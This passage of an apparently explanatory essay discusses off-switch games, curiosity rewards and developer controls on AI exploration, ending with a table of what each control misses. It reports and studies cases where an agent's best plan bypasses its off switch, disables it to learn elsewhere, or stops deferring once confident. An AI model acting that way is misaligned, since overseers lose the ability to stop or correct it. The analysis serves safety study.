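All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0. The user can't see which program the assistant has, so if the assistant always waits, the user should allow the program to run only on the new version, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs the old program without asking and waits only when it has the new one, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant's best plan therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though both want the same thing and the user makes no mistakes.

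This particular problem would go away if either the person or the assistant could tell the other everything they had seen. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information or allowing only limited communication can sometimes make the assistant defer less.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that the robot in their game can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. If there were another source, the robot might disable its off switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself. Uncertainty about what people want could therefore lead an agent to read their messages as well as ask them questions.

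An agent that expects to learn enough later may also see little reason to let people stop it now. This would do less harm if its prior included what people really want and the evidence led it to that answer. If its prior left that out, the agent could become confident in a wrong answer and stop deferring when people most needed to correct it.

Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

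### Comparing the controls

A curiosity reward is easier to see and adjust than a planner's reasons for exploring, because it is separate from the goal. But the reward doesn't depend on whether a discovery is useful, so an agent may investigate things its task doesn't require, including dangerous or private ones. A planner without a curiosity reward would investigate those things only if it expected the information to help it reach its goal.

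Instrumental exploration can also end on its own. The cheesecake-loving superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* stops trying new recipes once it expects only infinitesimal gains from them. But by then it has used up a galaxy, because its goal made even small improvements worth pursuing on a vast scale.

Making the goal more important makes useful information proportionally more valuable, but it can outweigh curiosity. If a developer multiplied all the caterpillar's rewards and penalties by ten, visiting the bush would be worth 1,800 more than staying, and an added penalty of 181 would no longer stop it. A curiosity reward that stayed the same size would have a tenth of its former influence.

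| What the developer changes | What else it affects | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the curiosity weight, or sets it to zero | The agent may fail to learn tasks with rare rewards | Habits the agent has learned, and exploration for its goals |
| Makes the curiosity bonus cancel out | Little in the long run, if the theorems' conditions hold | Exploration during training, and exploration for the agent's goals |
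| Lowers the discount factor | All long-term planning | Quick investigations, and searches for very large rewards |
| Lowers the agent's estimate of what it might find | Every decision that relies on the same belief | Exploration after new evidence changes the belief |
| Charges for an exploratory action | Other uses of that action | Other ways to learn the same fact |
| Puts a ceiling on the goal | The agent can't tell good results from better ones | Exploration that is worthwhile below the ceiling |
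| Removes a fact's effect on the reward | The agent may serve the developer's real purpose less well | Interest in other facts that still affect the reward |
| Makes the agent unsure what people want | The agent becomes less useful if it is too uncertain | Agents that become sure, distrust people's answers or can learn elsewhere |
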